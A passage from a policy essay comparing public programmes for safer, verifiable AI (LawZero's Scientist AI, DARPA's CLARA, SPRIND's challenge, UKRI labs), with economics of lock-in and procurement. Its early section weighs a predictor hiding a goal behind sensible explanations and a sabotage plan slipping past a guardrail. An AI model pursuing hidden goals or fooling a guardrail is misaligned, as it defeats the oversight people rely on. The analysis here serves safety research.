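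1. The harms in question require many wrong answers that fit together, or a few extremely wrong ones.
2. Among randomly chosen Predictors that are equally close to the training target, at most a small fraction *R* are dangerous.
3. Training can make this fraction larger by at most a factor *C*.
4. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. The last step follows almost directly from how the paper defines the two numbers. Showing that both are small is harder, and for that the paper relies on plausible arguments and further assumptions.

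A sabotage plan might succeed only if the guardrail wrongly approves 20 different actions. If one random Predictor in ten makes each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰ makes all of them. But a single false belief, such as that one supplier's software is always safe, could cause all 20 mistakes. Predictors with this belief might be almost as common as those that make a single mistake.

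Bengio and colleagues consider a related danger, that a process inside the network might pursue a hidden goal while giving sensible explanations. They reply that the process would either show up in those explanations or have to keep up a pattern of errors, which training penalises. This reply is convincing for errors that affect many ordinary questions, but less so for a Predictor that is wrong only in rare situations, because rare errors add little to the total penalty.

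The case also depends on several conditions:

- Developers never let the consequences of the Predictor's answers influence its training.
- They separate facts from claims reliably. The paper sets requirements for this step but gives no finished method for doing it.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the Predictor's starting assumptions to steer its answers towards harm.

Even if all of these hold, the argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, errors caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that developers build on top of one. The guardrail also assesses danger from the available evidence, so it will let a poisonous chemical through if all the evidence suggests the chemical is harmless. Britain's power-grid example had the same weakness, because a proof about the grid was only as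 good as the model of wind and demand.

For a funder who wants verifiable AI, the most important limit is that the theorem covers a training method but doesn't check the finished system. The proof of the seL4 kernel, by contrast, covered the code that ran on the helicopter. Someone who receives a trained Predictor could not run a proof checker on it to find out whether it is one of the rare dangerous ones. Canada and Germany have therefore bet on AI that might be safer by design, which is not quite the same as AI that people can verify.

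### Would it arrive in time?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, sums up two criticisms of Scientist AI. The first is that the approach may be less sound in practice than on paper. The second is that leading models are improving so fast, and at such cost, that it may come too late to matter. *AI Safety* is more favourable, but treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and controls on how people operate it.

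Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires only a different training objective and different data processing. If so, LawZero can use the same kinds of neural network and computer as everyone else, and would not face ICOT's problem of having to build special machines. But Bengio and colleagues' design does not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay to train its own from scratch.

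Wiblin also mentions an older objection, that customers want AI that acts, while Scientist AI only predicts. Bengio now believes the Predictor can become the core of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would make it much easier to sell, but the July safety case does not cover such agents.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There is theoretical reason to hope this is true, because the same training objective rewards accuracy and penalises deception. But checking many intermediate statements takes extra computing, and a guardrail that withholds answers will sometimes withhold useful ones. Only a comparison with an ordinary model of similar size can show how large the performance penalty is.

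Bengio and colleagues suggest starting cheaply by retraining an existing language model with their objective and their kind of data. Before anyone pays for a large model, the result would show whether honesty and reasoning improve. Canada and Germany could sensibly make their later payments depend on such a test.

### CLARA: learning built on logic

In 1983 DARPA set targets for the size and speed of expert systems but none for whether people could check their answers. In 2026 it made checking a condition of success in CLARA, which Grosof manages. He defines verifiability as automatically proving that a system's outputs are correct, so the programme is mainly about checking individual outputs.

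Companies already combine logic with language models. A model might turn a user's question into a formal query, send it to a separate reasoning program and report the result. DARPA's *CLARA* calls this the "tack-on" approach and considers it a limited way to provide safeguards. CLARA requires logic to be part of both how the system learns and how it reaches each answer, as in DeepProbLog, which used the rules of addition to train a network to read digits.

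One of Grosof's examples is a weapons system that must not attack a target too close to a school bus. With tacked-on logic, a neural network picks the target and a separate filter looks for buses. If the rule is built in, the system can conclude "attack" only through a proof that includes the distance to the nearest bus, and a person can read that proof.

The network still has to recognise the school bus. An applicant asked how such a system could offer guarantees when its perception is uncertain, and how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may fall inside the target area. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that it wants systems to give probabilities and show how reliable they are, for example with upper and lower bounds. That would help a commander judge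 the risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and write that limit into the rules.

CLARA also addresses the labour of writing rules, which confined expert systems to narrow tasks. When another applicant asked whether teams could assume that the rules already existed, for example in financial regulations, DARPA said no; teams may have to learn them from data. Grosof's evidence for the value of logic comes from the easier case, in which the rules are already written down, as they were in British nationality law. In a 2015 pilot that he worked on, a program checked compliance with an American banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process, with about a hundredth of the false alarms.

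### Six tests and two million dollars

CLARA runs for 24 months, with a 15-month feasibility study and then a 9-month proof of concept. Each team can receive at most $2 million for both phases, including up to $60,000 for winning two practical contests. Teams must pay for their own computing, and DARPA supplies no models. They may use language models, which count as a kind of neural network under the rules. DARPA aimed to make the awards on 16 June 2026 and have work start six days later. It would not say in advance how many teams it would fund.

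Grosof's briefing sets these tests for the teams that develop new methods:

| Measure | First 15 months | Last 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | Same |
| Explanation | Each step opens into at most ten more detailed ones | Same |
| Reliability | Better than a system built in the usual way, including on unusual cases | Same |
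| Computing time | Polynomial when the system answers questions | Also polynomial when it learns |
| Methods combined | At least one for learning and one for reasoning | At least two for learning and one for reasoning |
| Training data | No target | Less than the best existing system needs |

DARPA counts explanation as part of verifiability. Its sixth measure applies to a separate group of teams, which will build a shared software library and must show that the new methods work together in it.

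The limit of ten steps applies to each level of an explanation, so a proof can still be very long. Three levels of ten can hold 1,000 steps at the bottom, but a reader needs to read only ten at a time. The proof of Peter's British citizenship had eleven steps, so a CLARA system would have to group some of them under a heading such as "Peter had a qualifying parent".

Computing time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it grows with the square, doubling the size quadruples the time. Exponential time grows far faster, and a single extra item can double it. Reasoning with probabilities easily becomes exponential. A complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements needs 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 2¹⁰ entries are enough, 61,440 entries in all.

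That saving depends on finding groups that really are separate. An applicant pointed out that the structure is often unknown or changes, and that learning it might bring the exponential growth back. DARPA did not accept that this was inevitable, but agreed that learning the structure was one of the programme's technical challenges. The test is also fairly lenient, since a method whose running time grows with the tenth power of the problem's size is polynomial but useless for most purposes.

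The verifiability test is much stricter, because it requires full proof and allows no loss of accuracy. ICOT faced no such condition when it gave up part of its language's logical meaning for parallel speed. A CLARA team that made a similar trade would fail. If every team fails, DARPA will have learned within two years, for a modest sum, that verifiable methods still carry a performance penalty.

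However, each team proposes its own subject, data and best existing system for comparison. Independent evaluators check the results, but a team will naturally choose a subject that suits logic. The two contests offer some protection against this because the evaluators write the problems, but only after consulting the teams, and the contests count for only part of one measure. Success would therefore show that verifiable AI can match ordinary AI on some well-chosen tasks, but not how many other tasks are like them.

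### Germany's search for the next paradigm

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is also looking for a new paradigm, but doesn't ask whether people could check it. It opened the Next Frontier AI Challenge in May 2026 with €125 million. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) sets a goal of at least three European laboratories that can compete internationally in technology and finance. The challenge excludes improvements to existing designs. To qualify, a team had to promise an approach at least ten times better on one important measure, such as data use, energy use or the ability to keep learning.

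An international jury chose ten teams from five countries, and they started in July. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of them: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. Their projects include:

- AI for robots, and algorithms that invent industrial hardware;
- models that work directly on live measurements from machines and other real systems;
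- systems that keep learning from every interaction;
- automated scientific discovery;
- models trained on the weights of other neural networks, which are meant to make language models more efficient.

The last idea might one day also help people understand neural networks, but SPRIND presents it only as a way to save resources. A system that learns from every interaction would be harder to verify because it would keep changing, as XCON's rules did every day.

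The money comes in three stages, and the jury decides who continues:

| Stage | Teams | Maximum for each team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million |
| 2 | 6 | another €8 million |
| 3 | 3 | another €15.5 million |

SPRIND takes no shares in return, and in autumn 2028 it will help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors. The competition manages uncertainty better than Japan's programme did in the 1980s, because the agency doesn't have to know at the start which method will work. Stephen Squires took a similar approach at DARPA, where he funded several parallel computers and dropped those that made no progress.

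But Squires's machines could at least run some of the same programs. There is no common test for a team working on saving energy and a team working on continual learning, so the jury must weigh one kind of progress against another. The prospect of private money later will also influence the teams from the start. A founder who has to attract investors in 2028 has little reason to spend two years on proofs unless customers want them.

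### BOLD and SOFAIR

On 23 June 2026 Britain's public research funder, UKRI, announced two university laboratories that will share up to £60 million. It had originally planned to fund one laboratory with £40 million. Each of the two gets about £8 million at the start, and the rest depends on an assessment of its progress and plans in autumn 2026. Each must also spend £2 million on training at least ten doctoral students, which would provide some of the specialists a new approach needs to spread.

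SOFAIR, led by David Barber of University College London, will look for new designs for open-source models, including ones that run on widely available hardware. Barber says today's systems still give inaccurate answers and mostly have similar designs. BOLD, led by Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford, will study new ways of learning, AI that works alongside people, and robots. Foerster argues that Britain can't outspend the largest technology companies and should look for methods that are more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs".

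These aims overlap with safety, but UKRI justifies the laboratories mainly by cost, openness and less reliance on big technology companies. Open-source models are easier to check in one way, because anyone can study or test them without a company's permission, but this does not make them more interpretable.

The choice of ordinary hardware is sensible after what happened to the Lisp machines and ICOT's inference machines. If SOFAIR finds a better design, people can try it on computers they already own and will benefit as ordinary computers improve.

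### What each funder rewards

| Programme | Aim | Method | Measure of success | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero (up to C$300 million) | Safe AI, and national AI capacity | A predictor that training never rewards for consequences | Experiments that LawZero has proposed to test its safety case | "Up to" leaves room for smaller payments |
| CLARA (up to $2 million a team) | AI that proves its answers | Learning built on logic programs | Verifiability without extra errors, and five other tests | The last nine months are optional |
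| Next Frontier AI (€125 million) | Three competitive European laboratories | Any new approach that promises a tenfold gain | The jury's view of progress, then investment | Ten teams become six, then three |
| BOLD and SOFAIR (up to £60 million) | Cheaper, more open AI and less dependence | New designs and ways of learning | Early progress and sound plans | Assessment in autumn 2026 |

Only DARPA requires teams to achieve verifiability, and its funding limit for two years' work is less than SPRIND offers each team for the first stage alone. Neither SPRIND's two descriptions of its challenge nor UKRI's announcement mentions verifiability or interpretability.

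Funders that don't ask for verifiability can lose it by accident, as Japan did. In Stage 2 of the German challenge, the jury would have no reason under the published criteria to prefer a system that can prove its answers over an equally fast one that can't. It would even have a reason to drop the system with proofs if producing them made it slightly slower.

SPRIND could have avoided this without choosing a method. The tenfold improvement it asks for can be in any essential measure, and the measures it lists are only examples. It could have added to that list the effort needed to prove an answer correct, and let the teams work out how to reduce it.

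## What would make today's bets fail

The argument for spending public money on a new kind of AI has four premises:

1. A design that is safer, or easier to check, is possible.
2. Private companies will invest too little in it.
3. Public money can develop it until it is useful.
4. People will then use it.

All four premises have to be true. ICOT built its inference machine and reached its speed target, but hardly anyone outside the project wanted one. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument only a 24 per cent chance. A bet with those odds is still worth making if success would be worth a little more than four times the stake, and supporters think safe AI would be worth far more than that. Whether a safer design is possible depends partly on performance penalties that researchers have already measured. The rest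 of the argument depends on companies, budgets and customers.

### What companies already pay for

The best reason to expect companies to underinvest in safety is that it also benefits people they can't charge. Suppose a checkable controller for power grids costs $10 million more to develop than an ordinary one. It would save the company's customers $4 million in repairs and everyone else $20 million in blackout damage. Society would gain a net $14 million, but the company could recover at most $4 million, so it won't build the controller.

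This reasoning is much weaker for proofs about software. Faulty code hurts the customers who run it, so they will pay to avoid it. Investors have backed &Truth and similar start-ups on that expectation. OpenAI has even paid for research on sparse networks, despite the heavy computation they require.

A public programme loses its purpose if private money arrives for the same work, which is what ARIA expected when it cancelled its largest award. Funders can check for this before each round by asking applicants who else is working on the problem and what they would do without the grant. Supporters of public funding can reply that companies may stop once their own customers are satisfied, whereas a public funder can insist on open results. That is a good reason to fund libraries of proved facts, which become more useful as more people add to them, but a poor reason to fund a product that a bank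 would have bought anyway.

### Billions against millions

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what the largest American technology companies expected in October to spend on buildings and equipment during 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

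The programmes of the 1980s were also much smaller than private industry. The IPSJ Computer Museum puts the cost of the Fifth Generation project at about ¥54 billion over 11 years, or ¥4.9 billion a year. IBM alone spent about ¥370 billion on research and development in 1982. The table below counts the pound as $1.30, the euro as $1.15 and the Canadian dollar as 72 US cents:

| Public programme | Its spending in a year | Private spending in a year | Ratio |
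|---|---|---|---|
| ICOT | ¥4.9 billion | ¥370 billion (IBM's research) | 1 to 75 |
| LawZero, if it spent all C$300 million in one year | $216 million | $730 billion (the four companies' investment) | 1 to 3,400 |
| Next Frontier AI | about $64 million | $730 billion | 1 to 11,000 |
| Safeguarded AI | about $20 million | $730 billion | 1 to 37,000 |

In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. That cut was nearly ten times the combined budgets of LawZero, Next Frontier AI, Safeguarded AI and Britain's two new university laboratories.

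IBM's figure is for research, while the 2026 figures are mostly for data centres and their chips, which also run the companies' existing services, so we can't conclude that public programmes have shrunk by a factor of 50 or 500 relative to industry. IBM was also a large rival at the time. It earned a net $6.55 billion in 1985 (IBM, 2003), so 23 days of that year's profit would have paid for the whole Fifth Generation project, using Ishikawa's conversion of its cost into dollars.

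The ratios show that no public programme can win by training models as large as the companies'. At their 2026 rate, the four companies spend as much as LawZero's entire C$300 million in about two and a half hours. If the advantages of a checkable design appear only at the largest scale, no public programme will be able to demonstrate them.

But many useful projects cost little, as the seL4 proof and Canada's neural-network programme showed. A method that runs on ordinary AI chips also benefits from the companies' spending, just as Prolog benefited from ordinary workstations.

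A funder can test a design at three sizes, each ten times the one before, to find out early whether it will fail at scale. Suppose the checkable model makes 5 per cent more errors than an ordinary model at the smallest size, 10 per cent more at the next and 20 per cent more at the largest. The penalty doubles at each step, so a larger grant would only make the problem more obvious. If the penalty stays at 5 per cent, supporters can argue strongly that the state need only pay for the demonstration, because companies can then afford to build the large version, although this still depends on companies wanting to build it.

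The gap could also narrow if private spending fell sharply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that the spending of five technology companies, as much as $828 billion in 2026, is reducing their cash flow and worrying investors. A sharp fall would make cheaper methods more attractive, but whether those methods were also easier to check would depend on what funders had asked for in the meantime.

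### What it costs to reverse a lead

A better technology can lose to a worse one that started first. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a simple model. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces one of Arthur's examples, in which the benefit to the next user is:

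| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first user compares a benefit of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. That choice makes A slightly better, so the next user chooses it too, and nobody ever chooses B. Yet if the benefits rise evenly between the columns, 100 users of B would have gained 1,885 units in total, compared with 1,495 for 100 users of A.

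A government could pay people to choose B. The first payment must cover the difference between A's current benefit and B's starting benefit of 4. Each new user of B then adds 0.3 to its benefit, so the payments shrink until B needs no more help:

| Users of A when the payments start | Payment to the first user of B | Users who need a payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| 50 | 11 | 37 | 207 |
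| 90 | 15 | 50 | 383 |

If the government waits until A has 90 users, the first payment must be two and a half times as large. The total cost rises sixfold, because the government has to pay more users and pay each of them more. A payment smaller than the gap has no effect. If the government offers 14 units when the gap is 15, every user still chooses A and the gap keeps growing.

Arthur therefore doubted that ordinary taxes and subsidies could easily undo such a lead. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he advised a government with a clear favourite to support it from the outset. He also warned that nobody may know how good a technology will become, and that exploring many alternatives is expensive. One of his examples was the competition between gallium arsenide and silicon, the two chip materials that DARPA was about to fund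 under Strategic Computing.

Puffert also describes the main criticism of the model, made by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. If people can foresee that B will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. In the example, an investor who spent 63 units at the start would create an extra 390 units of benefit over the first 100 users, and could charge for part of it. A market should therefore get stuck with the worse technology only if nobody can foresee the benefits, or if collecting them costs too much. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that found its rival, the Dvorak layout, had an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent.

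Puffert replies that the real cases usually involve poor foresight, as AI certainly does. Nobody knows how good a checkable design would be after ten years of heavy use, and much of the benefit would go to people who never pay for it. This is a fair argument for public support, but the uncertainty also weakens the government's position, because officials don't know the numbers in B's row of the table any better than investors do. A technology that starts behind may also be worse.

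Lock-in is a much greater danger for designs that replace today's models than for tools that check their output. Anyone who adopts a sparse network or LawZero's Predictor has to give up an ordinary model and everything built around it. A proof checker works alongside the ordinary model, so it doesn't have to overcome that model's lead.

In Arthur's example, the payments fall as B spreads. A funder who subsidises trials of a new design can look for the same pattern. If the tenth company needs as large a grant as the first, or the early users leave when their grants end, adoption isn't making the design more attractive. One chatbot can quickly replace another, because a customer who rents a model over the internet can change supplier in an afternoon. Supporters can point to this as evidence that leads in AI are often short, but the chips, programming tools and trained engineers behind all chatbots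 change much more slowly.

### The reactor the Navy chose

In nuclear power, a state buyer did determine which design won. Reactor designers in the 1950s had several serious options. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs used heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

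But the US Navy chose light water because it allowed a reactor compact enough to fit inside a submarine. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that the Navy's early purchases and heavy spending on development gave light water a head start in the civilian market. This early support corresponds to the first columns of Arthur's table. By the time the other designs were ready, light water was too well established to displace. It now dominates the world's nuclear industry, although Cowan considered it inferior to the alternatives.

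The Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, a requirement that power stations don't have. A defence ministry that buys AI today may likewise want a system that runs on a small computer at the front line, and civilian users may inherit a design chosen for that purpose. If the ministry also asked for proofs, civilian users would inherit those too. A large purchase could therefore establish the wrong design if the tender lists the buyer's special requirements but no property that the supplier must prove.

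People who want governments to buy on purpose can reasonably answer that some design will win anyway, perhaps because it was first or had the largest advertising budget. Cowan's case also can't prove that light water was the wrong choice, because we can't know what would have happened if another design had won in the 1950s. Britain continued with gas-cooled reactors, and many of its later ones were years late and far over budget. Choosing the winner doesn't guarantee a lasting market either. *History of Technology Policy* reports that American utilities ordered 218 nuclear plants, yet it treats the industry as a case of rise and fall.

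### Does anyone pay for proof now?

Governments today are buying AI and encouraging people to inspect it, but mostly without asking for proof. The Orange Book called for proof from manufacturers, but it included no promise to buy the result.

Britain has a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for AI start-ups, which keep the intellectual property they create. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to provide models on British computers and try to halve the cost of each unit of output. The scheme's stated aims are national security, better public services and economic growth, and the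 announcement describes neither contract as a purchase of verifiable AI.

Arondite's work could still help a verifiable design indirectly. If the armed forces can switch models cheaply, established models have less of an advantage, and a ministry that later wanted proofs could try a model that supplied them.

Britain also wants a larger market in AI assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in this market and puts its 2024 value at £1.01 billion. It suggests that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI are removed, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year.

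An assurance company can examine an ordinary neural network as readily as a proof. It may prefer the network, since a system that takes longer to examine can bring in more fees. The market would favour verifiable designs if standards gave a proof a higher grade than a good test result, as the Orange Book did, and if buyers paid more for that grade.

Mandatory assessment of the most powerful models would be a stronger measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As outlined, these duties depend on how powerful and dangerous a model is, so a company would get no specific benefit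 from choosing a verifiable design.

Neutral rules can leave a safer design unrewarded, because tests can't rule out a rare failure, as Dalrymple argued for Safeguarded AI. The case for such rules is respectable, since a regulator should care whether a system causes harm, and a safer design ought to pass the tests more easily. But a system that fails once in a million uses has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A system proved never to fail in that way will pass too, and its maker gets no reward for the extra work. A regulator could correct this by accepting a checked proof in place of some tests, or by shortening the wait for uses in which every action must pass a proof checker.

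Safeguarded AI and CLARA are both due to end by mid-2028. If there are still almost no contracts that make proof a condition of acceptance by then, the researchers will finish with few customers, which is the problem Oakley identified after Alvey. Funders can watch for this by counting such contracts. A ministry can also announce what it would buy, and how much of it, if the research succeeds. This would meet the fair objection, from those who prefer to fund research first, that no ministry should require something that doesn't exist yet.

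### Trouble inside the programme

Even with willing customers, a programme can drift away from checkable AI because it measures something else. ICOT measured speed, and Germany's SPRIND may drift in the same way by measuring tenfold improvements. The first evidence will come when SPRIND's jury announces which teams go through to the second stage. If the jury's published reasons include speed, cost and originality but not whether anyone can check the results, the teams will conclude that checkability doesn't help them advance. SPRIND's defenders can say that it never promised verifiable AI, and that Europe will be better able to demand safeguards from laboratories of its own. That defence would be more convincing if SPRIND demanded the safeguards before private investors committed to a finished design.

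Recipients can also shape a programme to suit themselves, as large electronics companies did with Alvey and ESPRIT. CLARA's teams have some room to do the same, because they choose their own subjects. Warning signs include targets that become easier after the awards, and evaluators who have worked with the people they are judging. In a small field, though, the people who understand the work best often want the grants themselves, and a panel of outsiders might fund work that has no merit. DARPA's helicopter project suggests a compromise in which specialists build the system and professional attackers try to break it.

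Political priorities change faster than most research can be completed. The British government set aside the plan for Alvey's successor after an election and a change of ministers. The web page of the assurance roadmap, published in September 2025, already carries a note that it dates from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. A programme is in danger when ministers start to justify it only by jobs or national independence. Serving industry and defence as well probably protects a programme's budget, because it then has more supporters when the government changes. Protecting its purpose also requires a funding agreement that names the property researchers must be able to check.

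Some programmes continue because nobody has decided what would count as failure, as happened with ICOT's hardware work. Such programmes usually miss a milestone, then get a new one and keep the same budget. The best objection to strict stopping rules is that neural networks would have failed almost any test of commercial usefulness in 2004, when Canada began its small programme for them.

A government can afford to support a few researchers and their meetings for 20 years without any sign of a product, but it can't sensibly do the same for a C$300 million laboratory with its own computing infrastructure. LawZero's funding agreement should therefore set a date for the cheap retraining test that Bengio and colleagues proposed, and state which result would stop the later payments.
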